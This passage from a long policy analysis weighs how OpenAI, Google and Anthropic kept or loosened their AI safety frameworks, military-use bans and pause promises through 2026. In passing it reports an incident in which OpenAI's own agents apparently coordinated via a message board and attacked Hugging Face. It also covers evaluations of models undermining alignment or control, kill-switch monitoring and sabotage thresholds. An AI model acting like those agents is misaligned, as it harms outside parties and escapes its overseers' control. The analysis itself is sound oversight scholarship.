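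The halt rule is harder to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it didn't. Its defenders can reply that it listed new controls on 7 August and paused whatever work on Astra didn't meet them, which is roughly what the rule was for. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised those controls when it needed them. This objection is strong because a company that writes its safety standard when it already has a finished model to release will be tempted to write one the model can pass. Outsiders also had no earlier standard to compare the new controls with.

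OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November, a period in which the company released a model specialised for cybersecurity. There was still no sign of one by the end of November, when the framework was more than 19 months old. OpenAI had promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, so it could have kept that promise by reviewing the text without changing it.

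OpenAI has described its newer practices outside the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training through to release. OpenAI now trains models offline and has a system meant to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures are more specific than much of the framework, but OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without following the framework's amendment procedure.

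### The safety committee and the outside assessors

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI can slow down a release. He said the safety committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback.

Kolter was testifying in court, and a committee that existed only for show probably wouldn't have requested delays. But the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. The transcript that Not For Private Gain cites is dated 12 May. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, an agent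 left the first note on the message board that same day.

Outside testers would probably have missed the problem as well. They have usually seen only a finished model shortly before its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the incident arose much earlier. On 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees.

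OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations to take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

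NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of partners and quoted Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

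GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns. The six-week and four-month pilots fall short of this standard, though OpenAI calls them a first phase.

As with the computing power promised to the Superalignment team, Altman or his company made a generous public pledge and then delivered a narrower version. But Apollo, unlike the Superalignment team, can tell the public how OpenAI limited its work, so refusing to cooperate would hurt OpenAI's reputation. A company that expected embarrassing findings would have been less willing to agree to this, so the pilot is still moderately good evidence of a commitment to safety.

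### How well the three readings fit

OpenAI's safety staff changed a good deal during the same months. Its head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has been disbanded or reorganised. It would help to know how many people did the work before and after, and what power they had to stop a training run.

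The departures and the competitor clause are consistent with the view that OpenAI's commitment to safety weakened. The rest of the record is less consistent with it. By November 2026, OpenAI monitored and isolated its models more strictly than when it wrote the 2025 framework, and it had let outsiders examine parts of the company that had been closed to them a year before. Showing that OpenAI gave safety less priority would also require evidence that it used to treat equally dangerous models more carefully. No such evidence exists, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

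Correction is the better explanation for the period before July 2026. OpenAI wrote in the framework that "We build for safety at every step", but it put most of its effort into the last step, the release. It tested models before customers could use them and sometimes delayed their release, but it took more risks with models that only its own staff could use. That imbalance probably predates all of the revisions. OpenAI's response to the incident looks more like adaptation. However, Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, so nobody can tell how much the company would have changed without the publicity.

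The rewritten framework should help to distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI were serious about the halt rule, it would publish a standard that its next model might fail, rather than only write down what it did for Astra, since Astra has already passed that standard.

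## Google's and OpenAI's withdrawn bans on military use

OpenAI's Charter and safety framework contain few promises that outsiders could check. Bans on military work are easier to check because a single contract can violate them. Google and OpenAI both published such restrictions, withdrew them, and later signed contracts with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

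Google adopted its restrictions after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon's Project Maven, for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the following month, Kelleher reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

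### The list of banned applications

*AI at Google: our principles* set seven general objectives, such as building and testing AI for safety, and named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. The table shows them beside the closest passages in Google's *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced new principles.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Closest passage in February 2025 |
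|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, apart from the general reference to international law |
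| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google will "stay consistent with" those principles |

Google dropped the entries on weapons and surveillance from its list of AI applications it would not pursue. These were the two entries that named a kind of product. It kept the entry on overall harm, which had always weighed benefits against risks, almost word for word, and kept the entry on international law as a general intention.

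Even the weapons ban had limits. In the same 2018 post, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose or implementation" was also ambiguous. Injuring people isn't the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, even if an army uses it to choose targets, but "implementation" might cover that use. It's also unclear whether the list would have ruled out Project Maven, since software that identifies objects in drone footage facilitates an injury only if somebody acts on the result. Still, Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", so its employees had reason to take the list seriously.

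### The reasons Google gave

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the 2025 post. They organised the new principles around bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, recorded this clause in July 2026.

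Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common principles for it. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

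The argument about competition explains the deletion, because a company that wants democracies to stay ahead in AI has a reason to help arm them. The spread of AI and the common standards don't explain it, since Google could have followed any of those standards and kept its own ban on weapons, and its 2018 principles already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom ones. But Hassabis and Manyika never applied the argument about competition to weapons, and their post didn't mention that Google had removed a list of banned applications.

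### A safety framework on the same day

Hassabis and Manyika announced a new version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its rules for models that could help cause severe harm, in the same post on 4 February 2025. The table compares version 1.0, from May 2024, with version 2.0, from 2025.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that deliberately undermines human control | A possible topic for later | Two capability levels, with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at the lower one | Tighter |
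| Releasing a model with a dangerous capability | A menu of illustrative safeguards | General release only after an internal body approves a safety case | Tighter |
| Protecting models from theft | Security levels, not yet matched to capabilities | A recommended level for each dangerous capability that people could misuse | Tighter |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Candidates for later inclusion | Included alongside biological weapons | Wider |
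| AI that acquires resources and copies itself | A separate category | Removed; Google said the section on human control mostly covered it | Mixed |
| Frequency of testing | Aim: every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Looser |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Google "would put on hold" its work, or add other protocols | The response "may involve" putting work on hold | Looser |
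| What rivals do | No mention | Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on it | Looser |

A safety case is an argument, set out so that others can assess it, that a developer has reduced a model's severe risks enough. Requiring one for every dangerous capability that people might misuse is a real improvement on a list of options. The section on human control, which Google had left for the future nine months earlier, is also a real improvement.

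Dropping the testing schedule matters because version 2.0 still requires warning tests to leave a sufficient margin before the next round, but without a published interval outsiders cannot check whether they do. In version 1.0, Google planned warning tests that a model would trip at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach a dangerous capability. Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and the quality of its algorithms. Suppose the danger begins at 36 units, so the warning trips at 6. If Google tests at every sixfold increase, at least one test must fall between 6 and 36. If it tests at every tenfold increase, it could test at 5, find nothing, and test again at 50, when the model is already dangerous.

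The change from "would" to "may" is smaller than it looks, because Google had always allowed itself to add protocols instead of stopping. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mentions neither change and describes the new process for safeguards as "more rigorous". Version 2.0 covers more dangers and calls for better evidence of safety, but it leaves Google freer to decide when to test and whether to stop.

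Google has continued to strengthen the framework. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added thresholds for harmful manipulation, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. That version also introduced the comparison with competitors' risks. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a set of thresholds that apply earlier, to harm that is significant but not severe, and stronger protection against theft by insiders. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI calls it "a meaningful improvement" but criticizes Google for not explaining who can block a release.

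So a company can relax one kind of ethical limit while tightening another. The 2018 list covered harm that a customer might intend, whereas the framework's misuse rules cover "threat actors", such as terrorists and criminal hackers. An air force acting lawfully isn't a threat actor, and nothing in the framework stops Google from selling to that air force. Someone could sincerely believe both that democracies need AI in their weapons and that an AI escaping human control would be catastrophic. People use the word "safety" for both kinds of limit, which makes Google's two announcements seem more contradictory than they were.

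They may still have had a common cause. Hassabis and Manyika justified the new principles partly by competition, and in the framework Google made its precautions depend on whether competitors took similar ones. Competition could have led Google to loosen parts of both documents even as its concern about severe risks grew.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's restriction was much broader than Google's. Until January 2024, its usage rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI said it removed the ban because it wanted general rules that people could remember and apply, and because some national security work fitted its mission. It kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people.

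This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A ban on all military use would rule out helping an army hospital with its paperwork, but anyone could check compliance by looking at the list of customers. Checking a ban on causing harm requires knowing what a customer did with the model, which outsiders can't know on a classified network.

### The contracts that followed

In June 2025, OpenAI won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for purposes such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). By mid-July, the Pentagon had also chosen Google, Anthropic and xAI, Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

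The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have placed on the Pentagon.

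Google's most visible military product is GenAI.mil, a portal through which Pentagon staff use its Gemini models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the portal had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini for classified work too. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the deal covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Google also published version 3.1 of its framework that month, so for the second time in fifteen months it loosened its limits on military work while adding limits on dangerous models.

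OpenAI signed its own classified deal on 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". An amendment dated the same day allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, which run operations. A week later, campaigners protested against the contract by displaying model killer robots in front of the Capitol.

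OpenAI had by then revised the terms. It added a promise that its AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Altman said that agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a further change to the contract. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract really excluded the spy agencies. (Carson co-founded a political group that gets some of its money from Anthropic.)

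The Pentagon also seems to have wanted a more obedient model. In documents the government released, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision. If that is right, OpenAI may have resisted the request, but the public can't see enough of the contract to tell. The government blacked out the contract's entire section on "System Oversight".

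On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its GenAI.mil portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, now a larger system run by the software company Palantir, grew out of the project that Google's employees had forced their company to leave.

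### What the old bans had prevented

OpenAI could not have signed any of these contracts under its old rule, but the rule didn't necessarily hold the company back. OpenAI was free to delete it at any time and did so seventeen months before its first big Pentagon contract. The rule affected the order of events more than their outcome, because OpenAI could avoid being accused of breaking a promise by changing the rule before it signed.

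Google's case is less clear, because its 2018 list allowed a good deal of military work. The list might have allowed a portal that helps Pentagon staff with their documents. The classified deal is harder to reconcile with the list. It reportedly excludes fully autonomous weapons but no others, so Google's models could apparently help with a weapon that a person fires. The deal's ban on mass surveillance reportedly covers only Americans. In 2018 Google ruled out weapons of any kind, and surveillance that broke international norms in any country.

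Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 before it published its principles, which also suggests that staff constrained the company more than the list did. Google has kept its Pentagon contracts despite resignations in 2026. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June, declaring that "Google management has lost its moral compass", as Collins (2026) reported for TechRadar. By October two Google DeepMind researchers had also left, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

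Perhaps Google's leaders never much wanted the ban and accepted it when thousands of employees demanded it. If so, deleting it partly brought the policy in line with what they wanted, and the main change between 2018 and 2025 was that they feared their staff less. But a promise that lasts only as long as employees can enforce it is a weaker commitment than Google implied with the phrase "concrete standards".

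Google and OpenAI each deleted a ban and then did what it had prohibited, or something close to it. This is strong evidence that they became more willing to work for the military, but much weaker evidence that they became less concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If this sequence is ten times as likely at a company that has become more willing, someone who starts at even odds should be 91% confident that it has. For concern about catastrophic risks, the probability of the sequence might be 0.3 if that concern has fallen and 0.2 if it hasn't, because many people who worry about catastrophes also want their country's armed forces to have good AI. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the same person's confidence only to 60%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two likelihood ratios should be large, since Anthropic also signed a Pentagon contract that summer.

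### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it kept contractual bans on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court ruling.

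The government did more than end the contract. President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and describes the evidence offered for them as "slim."

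Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the company has had to challenge them in two courts. The California court blocked one designation in March and overturned it in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. It reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas. The judges rejected Anthropic's free speech claim as well, because they found that the Pentagon had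 excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

The ruling makes a restriction built into a model riskier for a supplier than one written into a contract. A customer can ignore a contract clause and argue about it later, but a model that refuses an order stops the customer from using it that way. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about their position.

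On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

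### Similar limits, different treatment

The limits that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic look much like those that OpenAI and Google have announced.

| Company | Earlier published limit | Limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms | No fully autonomous weapons; no mass surveillance of Americans (as reported) |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | No directing of autonomous weapons; no mass domestic surveillance; no high-stakes automated decisions |
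| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans | The same, with no Pentagon contract |

OpenAI says its contract protects these limits better than Anthropic's original one did, because the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety systems, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It also says it asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic.

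OpenAI's limits were probably less strict than Anthropic's, since the Pentagon accepted them a day after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms probably fit an "all lawful uses" contract, while Anthropic's didn't. The surveillance clause that OpenAI published refers to existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, and forbids only intentional surveillance, so it may add little to what the law already requires. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Personal hostility or politics may also have played a part, and the redactions make it impossible to rule that out.

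### What the refusal cost and what it signals

Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's classified systems. By September the department had moved about 90% of that work to other companies' models, Vincent reports. The surviving designation also stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. The appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, describing the damage as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The contract was worth at most $200 million, but a ban on all business with defence contractors could have cost Anthropic far more if the California court hadn't stopped it.

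Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of commitment if the company expected to lose a lot by it, and on 26 February it may not have expected the government to go so far. Its behaviour since March is better evidence, because by then it knew the consequences. There is no sign that it has offered to give up either limit to get the designation lifted.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. A company that cared mainly about recruiting and reputation might have thought this goodwill was worth losing a contract. But three competitors facing much the same customer chose to sign, which suggests that refusing wasn't obviously good for business. The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about these two limits.

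Anthropic's two limits on military use are not evidence that it wants to stay out of war. The company had signed up for military prototypes in 2025 and was negotiating to put Claude on classified networks when the talks broke down. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren. A company can therefore keep its limits and still know very little about how the military uses its model.

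The refusal is also weak evidence of how Anthropic handles the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Google gave up limits on use in February 2025 while strengthening most of its safety framework. A year later Anthropic did roughly the opposite. It kept two limits on use in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause developing dangerous models.

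## Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic made this promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, no AI company had published such a safety framework before, and eleven others have since done so. The policy was meant to settle how Anthropic would handle dangerous models before it had one ready to release.

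Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
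| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Tests for ASL-3 abilities, basic security, ordinary release precautions |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows some ability to act on its own | Security that most criminals and terrorists couldn't get past; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help from it |
| ASL-4 and above | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

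Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". To catch dangerous models in time, it planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model would trigger these warning tests, like those Google later planned, at about a sixth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic also anticipated pressure from competitors. It promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In a footnote, it said a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting"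 the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the company's directors. The promise to pause was therefore binding only as long as the board kept it in the policy.

### Looser rules before 2026

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy three times before it removed the promise. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it extended the time between regular tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin, because it thought the science of testing wasn't good enough to support a precise figure. A model's ability to act on its own no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically.

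In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) also admits to some lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area around the sixfold margin. These were small failures, and few companies would have reported them. But Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rules it had failed to meet.

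Version 2.0 also widened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. This made the promise to pause conditional in principle, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself on its first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

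In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. In May it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the model. It argued that attackers were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a released model than by stealing one. Later that month it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day. The argument about insiders is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it just before it had to meet the standard, when it had the most reason to find such an argument convincing.

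### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
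| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most states |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't do it |
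| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic's own plans are mostly activities, such as monitoring and reporting, while its recommendations are results that a developer would have to show it had achieved. Anthropic could carry out all of its plans and still release a model that it couldn't show to be safe, which the old policy had ruled out. However, the promise it gave up was about stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and as Williams and Freund stress, it didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

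Anthropic added two documents to make up for removing the promise. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. The second is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the trust must approve the report too.

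Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticisms. Anthropic said it was running trial reviews before its rules required any.

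The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain publicly how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it kept only the higher threshold for AI research. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy didn't require one. Even so, this looks more than any other change like removing a threshold because a model was about to cross it.

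*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, CNN) pointed out that Anthropic made the change in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute almost certainly didn't cause the change, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It will also make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar,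 but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or secretive, which is probably the most dangerous case. The standard of evidence also matters. Suppose three rivals have highly capable models and all are careful, but Anthropic has only a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that it will lack strong evidence about at least one of them, in which case it has no duty to match them before going ahead.

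According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting level applies whenever Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Still, Anthropic's promise to slow down when it is ahead has some value, because it applies when the company has time to slow down. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies only when OpenAI is behind.

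### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic defined the threshold for AI research more clearly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one. Anthropic also clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though any company can do so without a policy.

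Version 3.2, later that month, improved the policy by allowing the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and its rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports. None of these versions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in early December, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of versions.

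### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite in a post published the same day. It said it had hoped that thresholds would show everyone when AI had become dangerous, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also argued that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, so keeping the promise could eventually require it to stop. Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that if it stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

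Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique.

The evidence about biological risk is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but a laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high either. A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can still treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in May 2025. The ambiguity mainly makes a pause less likely to persuade anyone else. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show that risks are low but also can't convince others that they are high. He thinks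 a company that paused in that zone would mostly seem to be crying wolf.

Karnofsky's better argument is about incentives. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. A rule that attaches severe consequences to admitting danger does give a company a reason not to search thoroughly for it. But this is true of any safety rule with serious consequences, and the usual remedy is to have somebody else make the judgement. Anthropic instead removed most of the consequences and left outside review optional in most cases.

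Others partly followed Anthropic's example. According to the company, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have started to require them. But none of those laws has made a pause the industry standard, so Anthropic was right that it might have to stop alone. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known by February 2026 and did not prompt the rewrite. Those prospects help explain why a lone pause would achieve less than Anthropic had hoped, but not why it dropped the promise when it did.

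Anthropic says that no company can build some safeguards alone. Its example is protecting AI models from theft, and it cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible". This is a strange reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic had said it would pause when it couldn't meet the required standard, and a standard that nobody can meet is the clearest example of that situation.

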